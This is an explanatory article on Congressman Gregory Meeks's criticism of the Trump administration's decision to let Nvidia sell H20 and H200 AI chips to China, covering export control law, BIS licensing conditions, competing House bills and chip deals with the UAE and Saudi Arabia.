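# Gregory Meeks's criticism of loosened AI chip export controls on China

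## Who Gregory Meeks is and how chip exports are controlled

Gregory Meeks is a Democratic member of the US House from Queens, New York. He is the ranking member, or senior member from the minority party, of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee oversees export controls, the rules that forbid or restrict sending certain goods and technology abroad. Since 2025 the Trump administration has loosened those rules to let the American company Nvidia sell China two AI chips, first the H20 and then the much more powerful H200. Meeks has opposed both decisions, mainly on national security grounds, and has pressed the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, to explain them. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and he is in line to chair the committee from January 2027.

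### A Queens congressman and his committee

Meeks grew up in a public housing project in East Harlem and studied law at Howard University. According to his office's *Biography*, he worked as a prosecutor in Queens, was chief administrative judge of New York's workers' compensation system, and served about five years in the State Assembly. He won a special election to the House in February 1998 and, according to Voteview's congressional directory, was elected to each of the next fourteen Congresses. His district, now the Fifth, includes Jamaica and Far Rockaway.

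Little in Meeks's biography suggests expertise in semiconductors, but two parts of it are relevant to chips. His office describes him as a multilateralist, meaning he wants the United States to act through coalitions, and he co-chairs a trade task force in the New Democrat Coalition, a business-friendly group. He chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2023, the first Black member of Congress to do so, and became ranking member when Republicans took the House.

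House rules give the Foreign Affairs Committee jurisdiction over export controls, although the agency in charge of chip exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is part of the Commerce Department. Ed Royce, then the committee's chairman, offered the text that became the governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5040* (2018). President Trump signed ECRA that August as part of the annual defense bill. Chip legislation still starts in the committee. In January 2026 it advanced a bill from its current chairman, the Florida Republican Brian Mast, that would require a license to export certain chips, as Ripon Advance reported in *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act*.

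The House Foreign Affairs Committee writes export control law and questions the agency that applies it. David Luchins, a political scientist at Touro University, called the committee "really quite irrelevant" in The Jewish Press' *Likely Chair of House Foreign Affairs if Democrats Gain Control Pro-Israel* (2026), because the Senate approves treaties and ambassadors and appropriators allocate the money. He was discussing policy toward Israel, where that is a fair point, but it applies poorly to export controls.

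A committee chairman calls hearings, picks their subjects and most of the witnesses, and decides which bills come to a vote. House rules also allow a committee to issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents, and to delegate that power to its chairman. A ranking member can question witnesses, write letters, introduce bills and request licensing records under ECRA, but he can't compel anyone to appear. Meeks faced this limit in April 2026, when the committee voted on several export control bills. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, he complained that members should first have heard public testimony from officials including Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. As chairman, he could have scheduled that hearing himself. An administration can still resist a chairman's subpoena, which leaves the committee to bargain or go to court.

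Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the new Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), and they also won the Senate. The association states without qualification that Meeks will lead Foreign Affairs, but a Democratic steering committee must first pick the chairman and the party's members must confirm the choice by vote. The public record through December 4 shows no such vote. On that date, EconoTimes still called him ranking member in *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). An upset looks very unlikely because Democrats generally follow seniority, and Luchins could think of perhaps ten challenges in fifty years.

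### Why the United States controls AI chips

The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, which opens ECRA, allows export controls only to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" and so harm American national security, or to significantly further US foreign policy or meet international obligations. The government may use controls only as far as necessary, and only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy. Opponents of chip sales can cite the language on military potential, while supporters can cite the economy and the word "necessary".

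The present military case for controlling AI chips dates from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips, according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The stated worry was that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions, according to MLex's *US announces export controls aimed at restricting China's ability to produce high-end* (2022). BIS tightened the rules a year later.

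Eliot Kang, then an assistant secretary of state, explained in January 2024 why it is hard to sell chips to Chinese civilians while keeping them from the army. He spoke at the hearing recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024). Beijing merges military and commercial innovation under a strategy that American officials call military-civil fusion, so Washington has less confidence that a chip sold for civilian use will stay in civilian use. Kang also said that the United States protected technologies such as AI for national security, not economic competitiveness.

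Two years after that second remark, BIS made H200 exports possible. Kessler said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". His statement still refers to security, but security now includes commercial leadership.

### The H20 and the H200

The H20 is a deliberately weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with Biden-era limits, as Nextgov noted in *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). The H200 is not weakened in this way, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* ranked it as the company's second most powerful AI chip when the sales policy changed, behind the Blackwell line, which stayed off limits to Chinese buyers.

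BIS measures chips partly by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The table compares the published specifications of both chips with the ceilings in the January 2026 rule.

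| | H20 | H200 | Ceiling in the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | below 6,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | none |

The H200 has between six and seven times the raw processing power of the H20, but only a fifth more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Training a new model depends heavily on processing, while running a finished one often depends more on memory, so the H20 is better at running models than its headline score suggests. The export ceilings are also higher than the H200's specifications.

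Policy on the two chips moved quickly:

- **April 2025:** The Trump administration bars H20 sales to China.
- **July 2025:** The Commerce Department lets Nvidia resume H20 sales.
- **August 2025:** The government takes a revenue share, 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales to China.
- **December 8, 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25% cut, a date given by JD Supra.
- **January 15, 2026:** The BIS rule on H200 exports takes effect.
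- **February 2026:** The first license for H200 sales to China becomes public knowledge.

### Following one shipment

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 Nvidia wants to send a batch of H200s to a cloud computing company in China. The H200 falls under an entry for advanced chips on a list of controlled items kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so Nvidia can't legally export the chips without a license from BIS. Before January 2026 BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally have refused. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips under the two ceilings. BIS made the change without first inviting public comment, as ECRA allows, so Congress had to ask its questions afterwards.

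The new policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial would still apply if Nvidia shipped the same chips from a warehouse in a third country, or to a Chinese company's data center in a country such as Malaysia.

In its application, Nvidia must certify that it meets several conditions that protect American supply. The sale must not delay any order from a US customer or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. Total shipments of the model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what Nvidia has shipped for use in the United States, so if it had shipped 200,000 H200s for US use, it could ship at most 100,000 to China and Macau. Nvidia must also show that the sale doesn't break the separate bans on military users and uses, and that the buyer screens its own customers. Screening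 matters because cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, which lets customers use the chips remotely. Nvidia therefore has to list remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

BIS then reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Reviewers must consider the parties as well as the chip. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which it restricts exports for security or foreign policy reasons. Exports to these organizations require a license but are not banned outright, and BIS can and does approve sales to listed companies. Review can be slow, and Meeks said in April 2026 that BIS had "historic backlogs" that were costing American companies business. The committee passed his bill to require decisions within 90 days, which he probably would not have written if he wanted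 to stop chip sales by any means available.

If the answer is yes, the batch goes to an independent laboratory in the United States before export. The laboratory, which must have no financial interest in any party to the deal, confirms that the chips perform as the application describes. It may test a sample instead of every chip. Testing guards against an exporter shipping more powerful chips than it declared, but it can't show what the buyer will do with them.

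That depends on checks after delivery, which are the weakest part of the system. BIS promises to check the accuracy of certifications routinely, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, and its officers abroad can visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. A Senate subcommittee inquiry published on govinfo found that BIS lacked the money for enough of these visits and that its core computer systems dated from 2006. Meeks co-led a bill to strengthen enforcement, which would station more export control officers overseas, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who supported the H200 rule, also said at a January hearing on it that rules are only as good as the willingness to enforce them.

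An American license doesn't guarantee that China will let the chips in. The week BIS issued the rule, Nextgov cited a Reuters report that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chips could not enter the country.

### Meeks on export controls before 2025

Under President Biden, Meeks defended BIS more often than he attacked it. The clearest example is a February 2023 hearing, printed as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023). Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who was the committee's new chairman, accused BIS of approving technology sales to China "mindlessly". He said that in one six-month period it had approved licenses worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for the chipmaker SMIC, both on the Entity List.

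Meeks called it wrong and disingenuous to infer from totals like these that the transactions were bad. He argued that approvals will always outnumber denials because companies generally don't apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse. He is right, and this defeats any argument based on approval rates. It is a weaker answer to McCaul's dollar figures, which are large regardless of how much BIS refused, though nobody could assess them without knowing what the licenses covered. Meeks did not block McCaul's request to release the summary data, but he asked that an explanation from BIS accompany it because he thought the numbers alone could mislead the public.

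At the same hearing, Meeks said he wanted to compete with China through alliances, which he called America's "superpower". He said unilateral steps would work less well and alienate partners. He also warned against exaggerating the threat.

Meeks still supported restrictions. In November 2023 he and McCaul introduced a bill to limit American investment in Chinese technology with military uses, adding hypersonics and high-performance computing to the sectors Biden had covered by executive order, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *McCaul, Meeks Introduce Bill to Restrict Outbound Investment* (2023). Members passed it unanimously, according to a later committee hearing record. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, quoted Meeks on Beijing's effort to join its civilian and military sectors: "And here we are in the U.S. making their job even easier."

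He was talking about investment there, but in May 2024 he also sponsored an export control bill, the ENFORCE Act, which would have amended ECRA to keep foreign adversaries from exploiting American AI. Mast was also among its twelve sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) shows a committee vote of 43 to 3 in favor and no further action.

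## Meeks's case against selling H20 and H200 chips to China

Meeks made his case against the chip sales across two letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a hearing and a bill. He argued that advanced AI chips add to China's military strength, and that American sales matter because China can't yet make enough good chips of its own. He also argued that export controls exist to protect security and lose credibility when a government trades them for concessions. He therefore wanted the government to bar the sales.

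Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, made the point about trading in a July 27, 2025 letter on the H20 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). The points about military use and China's shortage come mainly from a January 12, 2026 letter on the H200, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Amo (2026). Amo is a Rhode Island Democrat and the Foreign Affairs Committee's vice ranking member. Meeks raised all of these points again at a committee hearing on January 14, 2026, and his bill of December 18, 2025 would write his conclusion into law.

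### What the chips could do for China's military

Meeks and Amo took their best evidence from the administration. On December 8, 2025, prosecutors announced they had broken up a ring smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, as chips with civilian and military applications. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, called them "integral to modern military applications". Hours later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In their letter, Meeks and Amo asked Lutnick whether he agreed with the Justice Department and, if so, how he could justify the sales.

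The timing was embarrassing for the administration, but the evidence is general. It shows that armed forces can use the chips but doesn't identify any Chinese weapon or unit that depends on them, and prosecutors announcing arrests have a reason to stress the stakes. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi made a more specific argument about the H20, pointing out that the administration had restricted it in April 2025 because, by its own account, the chip was helping Beijing develop AI that harmed American security.

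Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, accepts this part of the argument. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he listed command and control, surveillance, cyber operations and autonomous weapons among the military uses of AI. He also named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as companies working for the Chinese military.

Nvidia and the White House disagree with Meeks. An Nvidia spokesperson said the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a better answer about the H200 when he testified to another House committee on January 14. When a Democrat asked him about nuclear weapon design and military logistics, he replied that China already had chips that could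 do such work, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. He is probably right about tasks that need few chips, since Beijing can give its army priority for whatever chips it has. His reply is weaker for work that improves with more computing power, such as training leading AI models or running many copies of them at once.

Mast replied to Democrats at the Foreign Affairs hearing that the January 2026 rule already shuts out military users, including remote ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted AI models trained on the chips. If the buyer is a cloud company, neither it nor its customers may pass on a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to users not disclosed in the license.

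Meeks doubted that the administration would "pick the right customers from the start", Nextgov reported. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified that the ban on military use would be very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce. The critics have the stronger argument because BIS depends heavily on what buyers disclose and its checks after delivery are weak. The condition on weights looks especially hard to enforce because Chinese developers often publish their weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. BIS would have to prove which chips had trained a given model.

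At the hearing Meeks also cited the smuggling case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to court documents, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. (Meeks and Amo's letter says the ring exported that much, without mentioning that the total includes failed attempts.) Prosecutors allege that, in a related scheme, workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company and shipped the chips as generic computer parts.

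The smuggling case is good evidence that Chinese buyers badly want these chips. It is a weaker argument against licensed sales, because the smuggling happened while the United States was refusing licenses. A supporter of the sales could say that legal trade would shrink the black market. Meeks answered that approving only reputable customers would not remove the worry about smuggling and diversion. That seems correct, because buyers who can't get a license would still want chips and could look for them in the licensed stock already in China.

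### How many chips China can make

An American refusal to sell would achieve little if China could make all the chips it wanted, but Meeks and Amo cited a projection that China would not produce a chip with the H200's processing power until 2028. Mast, who agrees with them on this point too, told the hearing that Chinese manufacturers trying to make 100 advanced AI chips are lucky if 30 work.

White House officials took a different view of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In a letter to Lutnick, John Moolenaar (2025), the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, summarized their reasoning as reported by Bloomberg. The officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses the more advanced Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026. If they were right,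 refusing to sell the H200 would give Huawei the Chinese market without slowing China down much.

Moolenaar thought the comparison misleading because Huawei's system beats Nvidia's by using more than five times as many chips, which makes it a poor measure of how much computing power China can build in total. He also said that key parts of the 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, and that a Huawei shell company had obtained nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. The Commerce Department had since acted against that supply. The 910C's planned successor, the 910D, was less advanced, which he took as a sign that Chinese factories could not match the foreign ones.

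Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) that the United States was "generations ahead" on chips, but that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years. But Huang's figure for the rest of the world covers semiconductors in general, and sales of AI chips have grown much faster.

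The evidence available when Meeks wrote indicates that the shortage was real. But he described it as temporary, so this part of his argument gets weaker as 2028 approaches.

Huang and the administration also argue that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers write AI software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Huang warned that if American companies abandon the market, China will build a complete set of chips and software and export it. Mast similarly told Fox News in December 2025 that the H200 decision was part of a strategy to increase American market share and widen the lead in AI.

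Meeks doesn't answer this argument in either of his letters, which is the largest gap in his written case. Beijing's behavior supplies part of an answer. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents to keep the H200 out and companies not to buy it unless they had to. A government that discourages imports for the sake of its own chipmakers is unlikely to let a lasting dependence develop. The same policy would also limit the military benefit that worries Meeks, since fewer chips would reach China. But it may not have deterred every buyer. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported in November that documents showed the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies, though approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered.

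### What a limit of half allows

Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the administration was not "opening the floodgates". He pointed to the rule's limit, under which Nvidia can ship at most half as many H200s to China and Macau as it has shipped for American use.

BIS's introduction to the rule states this limit in units of product, while the binding text uses total processing performance, a measure of computing power. For a single model, the two give the same result. A million H200s at about 15,800 each total 15.8 billion, and half of that is 7.9 billion, or 500,000 chips. The limit is a running total from the model's first commercial shipment in the United States, not an annual quota. Each product has its own limit, so exports of a comparable AMD chip would not count against Nvidia's.

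Those 500,000 chips would have as much raw processing power as about 3.3 million H20s. They would also outnumber the chips smuggled to China in 2024 across most of the range Meeks and Amo cited, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The limit ensures that American customers, who can also buy Blackwell chips, have received twice as many H200s as Chinese customers. It does not depend on how many chips China can make. Moolenaar had argued in July 2025 that controls should be based on what Chinese companies can produce, and Meeks's concern about the shortage suggests the same benchmark.

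### Export controls as a bargaining chip

Meeks began asking about trade talks before the administration reversed its H20 ban. At a hearing on June 12, 2025, he asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any export controls to give the administration leverage in trade negotiations. Kessler firmly denied it and said BIS imposed controls for national security and foreign policy reasons.

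The next month Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", meaning the rare earth magnets whose export China had restricted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" used in talks in Geneva and London. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi wrote that these statements contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony. They nearly do, and Bessent's is the more damaging because the Geneva talks took place before Kessler testified. But Kessler was describing why BIS imposes controls, and a government can restrict a chip for security reasons and later trade the restriction away.

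Meeks and Krishnamoorthi then offered Lutnick two possible explanations. Either the H20 was dangerous in April and the administration was now letting China have it, or the chip was not dangerous and the administration had restricted a major American company's sales to gain leverage over tariffs.

The administration's best defense is a third explanation, that the April ban may have been justified but access to Chinese minerals may have been worth more. American weapons makers need those minerals, as the letter acknowledges, and ECRA allows controls that serve foreign policy as well as security. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi responded that China had clearly won the exchange. Their stronger point is that if withholding magnets got Beijing access to chips once, it has a reason to withhold magnets again. Allies may also doubt Washington's sincerity when it asks them to restrict their own sales on security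 grounds.

The two Democrats were less careful about Huang's influence. They cited a New York Times report that Trump had made the H20 decision by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang, and wrote that this "would indicate" that Trump had not consulted the relevant cabinet secretaries. *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, states this inference as fact.

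Meeks repeated his main charge at the January 2026 hearing, saying that Trump was "desperate to resolve the trade war he started" and had made several concessions to China.

### The government's share of the money

In August 2025 Trump said he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's H20 sales to China and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%, according to Fortune (2025). Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025) reported that six Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 15 to ask who had negotiated the deal and where the money would go. Meeks did not sign their letter, and he appears to have made no public statement about the revenue share that month.

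Meeks's first clear objection on record, in the January 2026 letter, concerns the 25% share of H200 sales. He and Amo called the share likely illegal because ECRA forbids the government to charge fees in connection with export licenses. They also said it created a "perverse incentive" to approve more chips than security would justify. In December 2026, Meeks said that Nvidia's general counsel had considered the H20 share illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026).

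The January 2026 export rule doesn't mention a 25% share. Two days after Meeks and Amo wrote, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and the export rule gives favorable review only to chips exported from the United States after testing there. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) noted that the tariff would presumably apply to chips bound for China when they enter the United States.

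The tariff makes the legal objection harder to win, because a duty on imports is not on its face a fee for an export license, though a court might still look at how closely the two are linked. The tariff does not address the worry about incentives. If chips worth $1 billion enter the country on their way to China, the government collects $250 million. The tariff also leaves the chips' processing power unchanged. It might discourage some buyers if Nvidia raised its prices to cover it, but it does not restrict what the remaining buyers do with the chips.

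### Meeks's ban and Mast's review

Meeks introduced H.R. 6879, the Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act (RESTRICT Act), with 13 other Democrats on December 18, 2025. The U.S. Congress' *RESTRICT Act* (2025) would require BIS to deny every license to export advanced data center chips to companies that are located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose parent company is headquartered in one. The term covers Hong Kong, Macau and a Commerce Department list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the ban also applies to companies with Chinese parents, a Chinese firm could not avoid it by building a data center in Malaysia.

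The bill would let approved American companies place chips in other countries without a license if they kept ownership and control of them, which matters for data centers in the Gulf. To qualify, a company could have no more than 10% ownership from countries of concern and would need strong security, customer screening and annual audits or attestations. The ban would end after five years. If Congress had passed the bill in 2026, the ban would have lasted about three years longer than the chip shortage Meeks and Amo projected, although BIS could revise the list of covered chips after two years.

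The bill's ban would probably not cover the H20, the chip Meeks complained about in July 2025, unless BIS judged it "substantially similar" to a covered chip. The bill defines advanced chips mainly by how BIS classified them on January 1, 2025, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the limits in force on that date.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, on the same day, modeling it on Congress's review of arms sales. As introduced, the bill covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), and gave Congress 30 days to review a proposed sale. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that members later added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

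| | RESTRICT Act (Meeks) | AI OVERWATCH Act (Mast) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops a sale | BIS, which must refuse the license | Congress, by passing a joint resolution |
| H200 sales to China | Forbidden | Possible after review |
| H20 sales to China | Probably still possible | Subject to review in the original version |
| Blackwell sales to China | Forbidden | Forbidden for two years |

The first row matters most because a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. Meeks's bill would make refusal automatic, while Mast's would give opponents notice and a vote, which they would often lose.

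The committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. The three who did not support it were all Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), and the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) listed Meeks among the supporters. Meeks said he wished the bill "directly prohibited the sale of H200s" but praised its safeguards and the power it gave Congress to review sales. Most Republicans supported giving Congress that power, but the committee rejected, on a party-line vote, Amo's proposal to add a statement that selling H200s to China, which the president had allowed, endangers national security.

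David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had not taken a position when the committee voted. There is no public record of a full House vote since then. Meeks's own bill has not had a committee vote, and PolicySoup's *RESTRICT Act* (2025) still listed it in committee in September 2026. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

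## Allies, Gulf states and chips that reach China through other countries

A ban on selling chips to Chinese companies, such as the one in Meeks's bill, leaves them other ways to get computing power. A dealer in a third country can buy chips legally and pass them on to China, a practice called diversion. A Chinese manufacturer can buy chipmaking tools from the Netherlands or Japan and make more chips itself. Chinese developers can rent time on Nvidia chips in a data center in a country such as Malaysia, which BIS generally allowed until November 2026. Meeks has said a good deal about the Gulf states and toolmaking allies but very little about rented chips.

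### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its final days, the Biden administration tried to control how many advanced chips almost every country could buy. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, had no national limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Every other country needed licenses for large orders and had a national limit of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s.

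Buyers could get around a national limit in two main ways. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without using up its country's allowance. Companies that met security standards could win advance approval to build data centers in the middle group of countries, but an approved American company could place no more than 7% of its computing power in any one of them. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

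The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before that deadline. It argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the Biden plan would have "handed over key markets to China", MeriTalk reported.

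The diplomatic complaint was a good one, because the middle group included Poland and Estonia, both NATO members, as the think tank CEPA pointed out. Cruz's argument was weaker in the short run, because China couldn't make enough AI chips for itself and so was poorly placed to take over foreign markets. Dropping the rule also removed the one measure that would have capped the number of chips accumulating in countries like Malaysia. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally rescind the old rule for another 18 months. In the meantime, it enforced the license requirement only for certain countries, including most of the Middle East, and for companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

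Meeks appears to have taken no public position on the Diffusion Rule or its withdrawal, and his other views could support either side. He dislikes unilateral measures that alienate partners, and the rule could fairly be called one, since it limited how many chips Poland could have. But he also worries about chips being diverted to China, and his RESTRICT Act would let approved American companies place chips abroad under security conditions, much as the Diffusion Rule did.

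### The 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses after May 2025. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, Nvidia announced that it would send 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a new Saudi AI company with a 500-megawatt data center under construction, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). The UAE's deal was potentially much larger, as Reuters' sources said the country might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, carried by KSL). One year's imports would be ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical country over about three years, though the chips are not the same model.

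Meeks does not seem to have commented on the chip deals at the time. He first clearly objected on December 22, 2025, in a letter to Kessler written with Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Most of the letter, summarized in Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), concerned H200 sales to China. But the two Democrats also complained that Kessler had approved tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, for the UAE and Saudi Arabia the month before. They wrote that he did so despite concerns about both countries' human rights records and "close relationships" with China.

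Protecting human rights is a legitimate ground for export controls, since ECRA names it as part of the foreign policy that controls may serve. But Meeks and Warren did not explain how these chips would contribute to abuses. Their objection about China is more serious because the November approvals covered Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy at all. The Commerce Department had allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 the equivalent of up to 35,000 each.

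G42's history gives some support to the worry. According to CEPA, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024 on conditions that included G42 cutting ties with Chinese technology firms. The approval also supports the other side's argument, because it means a Democratic administration had judged the risk manageable with the right terms.

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly defended the Trump administration's deal with the UAE, telling The Hill for its article *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* that the country had made "historic commitments" to align its security regulations with American ones and prevent chips from being diverted. She also said the deal would help ensure the world builds its AI on American chips. Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that export controls were never meant to cover "friends, allies, strategic partners".

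These promises answer Meeks better on chip theft than on chip rental. Inspectors can count the chips in a few large, known data centers, so stealing thousands of them would be hard to hide. It is much harder to see from outside who is renting them. CEPA also doubted that BIS had the staff and money to enforce whatever security terms the two governments agreed on.

### The UAE becomes a trusted destination

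On July 10, 2026, BIS went further and let some buyers in the UAE receive AI chips without a license. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that determine which exports need a license. It removed the UAE from the groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4), and added it to a group for trusted partners (A:5).

The new status does not open the whole country. Under the rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), license-free chips may go to:

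- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027
- eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries

Other companies still need either a license or BIS's approval to join the list. G42 and Core42 must either become American companies by the April date or apply to stay on the list. The Commerce Secretary decides on new companies within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary license applications, have no stated role in these decisions.

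In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the UAE's upgrade to A:5 mostly by citing the military partnership, including Emirati support for a US operation called Epic Fury. BIS also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, and it keeps an export control officer in the country. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the UAE's place in A:5 "sits oddly" because the country belongs to none of the four international export control regimes.

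Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat on his committee, signed a protest letter to Lutnick on August 19. They objected that the Commerce Department had offered no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its technology cooperation with China, or that G42 had adequate safeguards (Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked Lutnick how the UAE had changed its conduct to justify the decision, whether the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had agreed to it, and whether the White House had requested it.

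In the letter, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove also raised the Trump family's business interests. Days before the January 2025 inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had co-founded. They cited reports that the family received about $187 million from the sale. Kessler had testified in July that he never discussed export restrictions on the UAE with the company or the family, but he did not say whether Lutnick had. The payment is a good reason to ask who made the decision and why, but it doesn't show that money influenced the decision.

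Parts of the letter overstate the case. The two Democrats wrote that countries in D:3 and D:4 are subject to US arms embargoes, but embargoed countries are in a different group, D:5, and the UAE was never comparable to them. They also wrote that the department had given no justification, when it had given several. But the reasons BIS published mostly do not address their question about what changed in the UAE's conduct toward China.

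### Controls made with allies

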